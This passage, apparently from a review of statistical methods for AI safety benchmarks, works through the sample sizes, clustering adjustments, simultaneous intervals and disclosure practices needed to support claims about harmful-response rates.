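If the true failure rate is 1%, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of observing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. None has the 2,995 prompts needed for a rate of 0.1%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can support claims about common harms but are far too small to support claims about rare ones.

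#### Bounding one rate and detecting a difference

Of the two tasks in the table, showing that a model's failure rate is below a limit takes far fewer prompts than showing that the model is safer than its predecessor, so a suite can be large enough for the first but not the second. If a model has no failures on 299 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is below 1%. Detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided test.

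Kaur's figures for the comparison assume that the two models answer separate sets of prompts. The gap narrows if both answer the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, about 1,900 prompts would be enough for the one-sided test.

#### How much a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur also treats a clean result as evidence between two hypotheses: that the harm rate is some unacceptable value $p$, or that it is half as high. A clean result on $n$ independent prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by

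$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

For $p=1\%$, cutting those odds tenfold takes 458 prompts, and cutting them a hundredfold takes 915. For $p=0.1\%$, each takes about ten times as many prompts. Kaur bases the required factor on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the evidence must cut the odds a hundredfold.

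A clean result, with no harmful responses, can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and hypothesized rates of $p$ = 1% and $p/2$ = 0.5%, even one harmful response favors the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts about five. A clean result and a single failure are equally informative when $p$ is about 0.13%. As $p$ falls further, a clean result provides less evidence, but one failure still nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. If $p$ is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve those odds, and Kaur argues that developers then need evidence other than benchmarks.

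The same reasoning applies to expert attacks if each complete campaign counts as one trial. The 100 messages an expert might send in a campaign are not independent tests, because the expert adapts each one to the last reply. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. Readers cannot tell these situations apart from an attack success rate alone.

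#### Checking the assumption of independence

All the prompt numbers above assume independent trials. Kaur acknowledges that clustering makes clean results less informative, but does not recalculate the audit to account for it. Clustering matters a lot in AdvBench, whose 520 prompts describe only 58 distinct behaviors. The table uses the beta-binomial model and treats these prompts as 58 families of nine.

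| Assumed $\rho$ within a behavior | 95% upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.79% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.25% | 9.1% |

With a $\rho$ of 0.3, AdvBench no longer meets the 5% standard at a harm rate of 1%. A clean result would cut the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of 3.3, compared with 13.7 under Kaur's formula. Without any assumption about $\rho$, the upper bound is 5.0%. Clustering strengthens Kaur's finding that current suites are too small for rare harms, but the finding that they are adequate at 1% depends on weak correlation.

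Dividing a suite into categories has an even larger effect. With no failures on the 400 HarmBench prompts, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.75% if the prompts are independent. The harassment category has only 25 prompts, so its bound is 11.3%, or 17.9% if the bounds for all seven categories must hold together. Kaur's conclusions about whole suites therefore do not apply to category scores.

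### What developers have disclosed

Kaur also reviewed nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025, including Google's reports on Gemini and Gemini 1.5. Only one result in the nine documents came with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the documents gave the information about dependence that a reader needs to interpret a harm rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it does not cover the 2026 system cards.

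The result with both counts comes from the 2023 Claude 2 model card discussed earlier, which reports four flagged prompts among 328, with five responses to each prompt. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, an observed rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. The card also reports that the model failed in about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt, but gives no figure for the other three.

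#### The proposed reporting table

Kaur proposes a standard table that developers would fill in for each harm category and model. Its 22 fields fall into six groups:

| Subject | Information to publish |
|---|---|
| Test | Harm category, method of attack, and whether a trial is a prompt or a campaign |
| Counts | Trials, harmful results, and responses per prompt |
| Dependence | $\rho$ or an upper limit for it, and the effective sample size |
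| Precision | Exact upper bound, bound adjusted for clustering, smallest difference of interest, and power |
| Evidence | Success rates of the test against unsafe and safe models, the factor by which the result changes the odds, and the factor required |
| Scope | Similarity to real use, consistency across rewordings, results on new attacks, the claim supported, and whether the harm may be too rare for a benchmark |

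A developer already has most of this information. The success rates are harder to obtain because they require testing a reference model that has the dangerous ability and one that is acceptably safe.

The proposal calls for a 95% bound in each category, so ten completed tables would contain ten pointwise bounds with no joint guarantee. A field for the number of categories and the joint confidence level would fix this. The proposal also has no field for the grader's sensitivity and specificity. It uses $m$ for responses per prompt and puts the same $m$ into the formula for effective sample size, so a developer with one response per prompt would report no loss from clustering, even if all the prompts came from a few templates. The table should have a separate field for the number of prompts in each family.

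### One category table recalculated

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* reports enough counts for readers to calculate simultaneous bounds. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, of which 854 were harmful, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt once. The study's persistence rate is the proportion of a category's harmful prompts that drew a response harmful in the same category. The four categories' prompt counts add up to 854, so no harmful prompt belongs to two of them. Max-t bounds would therefore have almost no advantage over a Bonferroni correction.

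The first interval for each category is the published one. The others are Wilson intervals at a 98.75% confidence level, which gives the intervals for all four categories a joint confidence level of 95%. The last column assumes that the prompts came in related groups of five with a $\rho$ of 0.3, as in the running example. The study reports no such groups, so this column is a sensitivity test rather than an estimate.

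| Category | Harmful responses / harmful prompts | Rate | Published interval | All four, independent prompts | All four, $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 24 / 329 | 7.3% | 5.0–10.6% | 4.5–11.7% | 3.5–14.5% |
| Self-harm | 12 / 106 | 11.3% | 6.6–18.8% | 5.7–21.2% | 4.1–27.4% |
| Sexual | 47 / 189 | 24.9% | 19.2–31.5% | 17.9–33.4% | 15.2–37.9% |
| Violence | 19 / 230 | 8.3% | 5.4–12.5% | 4.8–14.0% | 3.7–17.6% |

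The published interval for sexual content lies entirely above those for the other three categories. With simultaneous intervals, the sexual content interval overlaps the one for self-harm, and with a $\rho$ of 0.3 it also overlaps the one for violence.

Two categories' intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap is a cautious way to compare them. The researchers calculated such differences by resampling the 1,250 interactions 100,000 times. The closest two categories, sexual content and self-harm, differed by 13.6 percentage points, with a simultaneous interval of 2.8 to 23.9 points. The researchers had specified three comparisons in advance. Correcting for all six possible pairs would still leave the lower limit almost 2 points above zero, so the ranking does not depend on the decision to test only three.

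This result depends on the prompts being independent. With groups of five related prompts, a within-group correlation $\rho$ of about 0.15, close to the value implied by *BioDisclose*, would be enough for the interval to include zero. At $\rho = 0.3$, the differences from hate and violence would remain clear, but the difference from self-harm would not.

Even the widest intervals apply only to this set of prompts and to the two models combined. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity, not to match real traffic. A persistence rate of 24.9% is therefore not the rate for GPT-5.1 alone, or for sexual requests from actual users.

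#### The public prompts

The same study repeated its analysis on 600 public prompts, each answered by six models, with a language model as grader. It resampled prompts with their six responses kept together, which is correct for a pooled rate. The interval for the share of responses more harmful than their prompts was 4.5% to 7.4%, almost twice as wide as it would be if all 3,600 results were treated as independent. This implies a $\rho$ of about 0.5 between models on the same prompt. For the share of responses less harmful than their prompts, the implied $\rho$ is about 0.9, so the 3,600 results carry as much information as about 650 independent ones.

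The public category rates, by contrast, have no intervals. Sexual content again had the highest persistence, at 26 of 96 results, or 27.1%. Six models answered every prompt, so those 96 results come from only 16 prompts. Violence was next at 20.6%, only 1.4 standard errors lower even if all the results are independent. The public data are therefore consistent with the first ranking but add little support for it.

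The study used Holm's correction for its comparisons between models. Grok 4 gave harmful responses more often than each of the other five models. Its responses also exceeded the prompts in harmfulness more often than those of four of these models, but the difference from the fifth, DeepSeek V3.1 (9.7% against 7.8%), was not significant after correction. These tests support claims about which models differ, but they don't provide simultaneous bounds on any model's category rates.

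#### Software

Free software can now do many of these calculations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that reads a table with one result per prompt. The library calculates Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, resamples whole clusters, and applies Holm's or the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to comparisons between models, separately by category if the user wishes.

Chandrahas demonstrated the method on nine models' published MMLU scores. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, although their uncorrected p-values were roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Only total scores were available, so Chandrahas had to assume independent questions and could not compare the models question by question, even though they had all answered the same ones.

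The corrections in evalci apply to p-values for differences between models, and the paper describes no simultaneous intervals across categories. An evaluator can add a Bonferroni correction by raising the confidence level of each category's interval. If the prompts are clustered, categories with no harmful responses still need a separate exact or beta-binomial bound, because evalci handles clusters only with a bootstrap.
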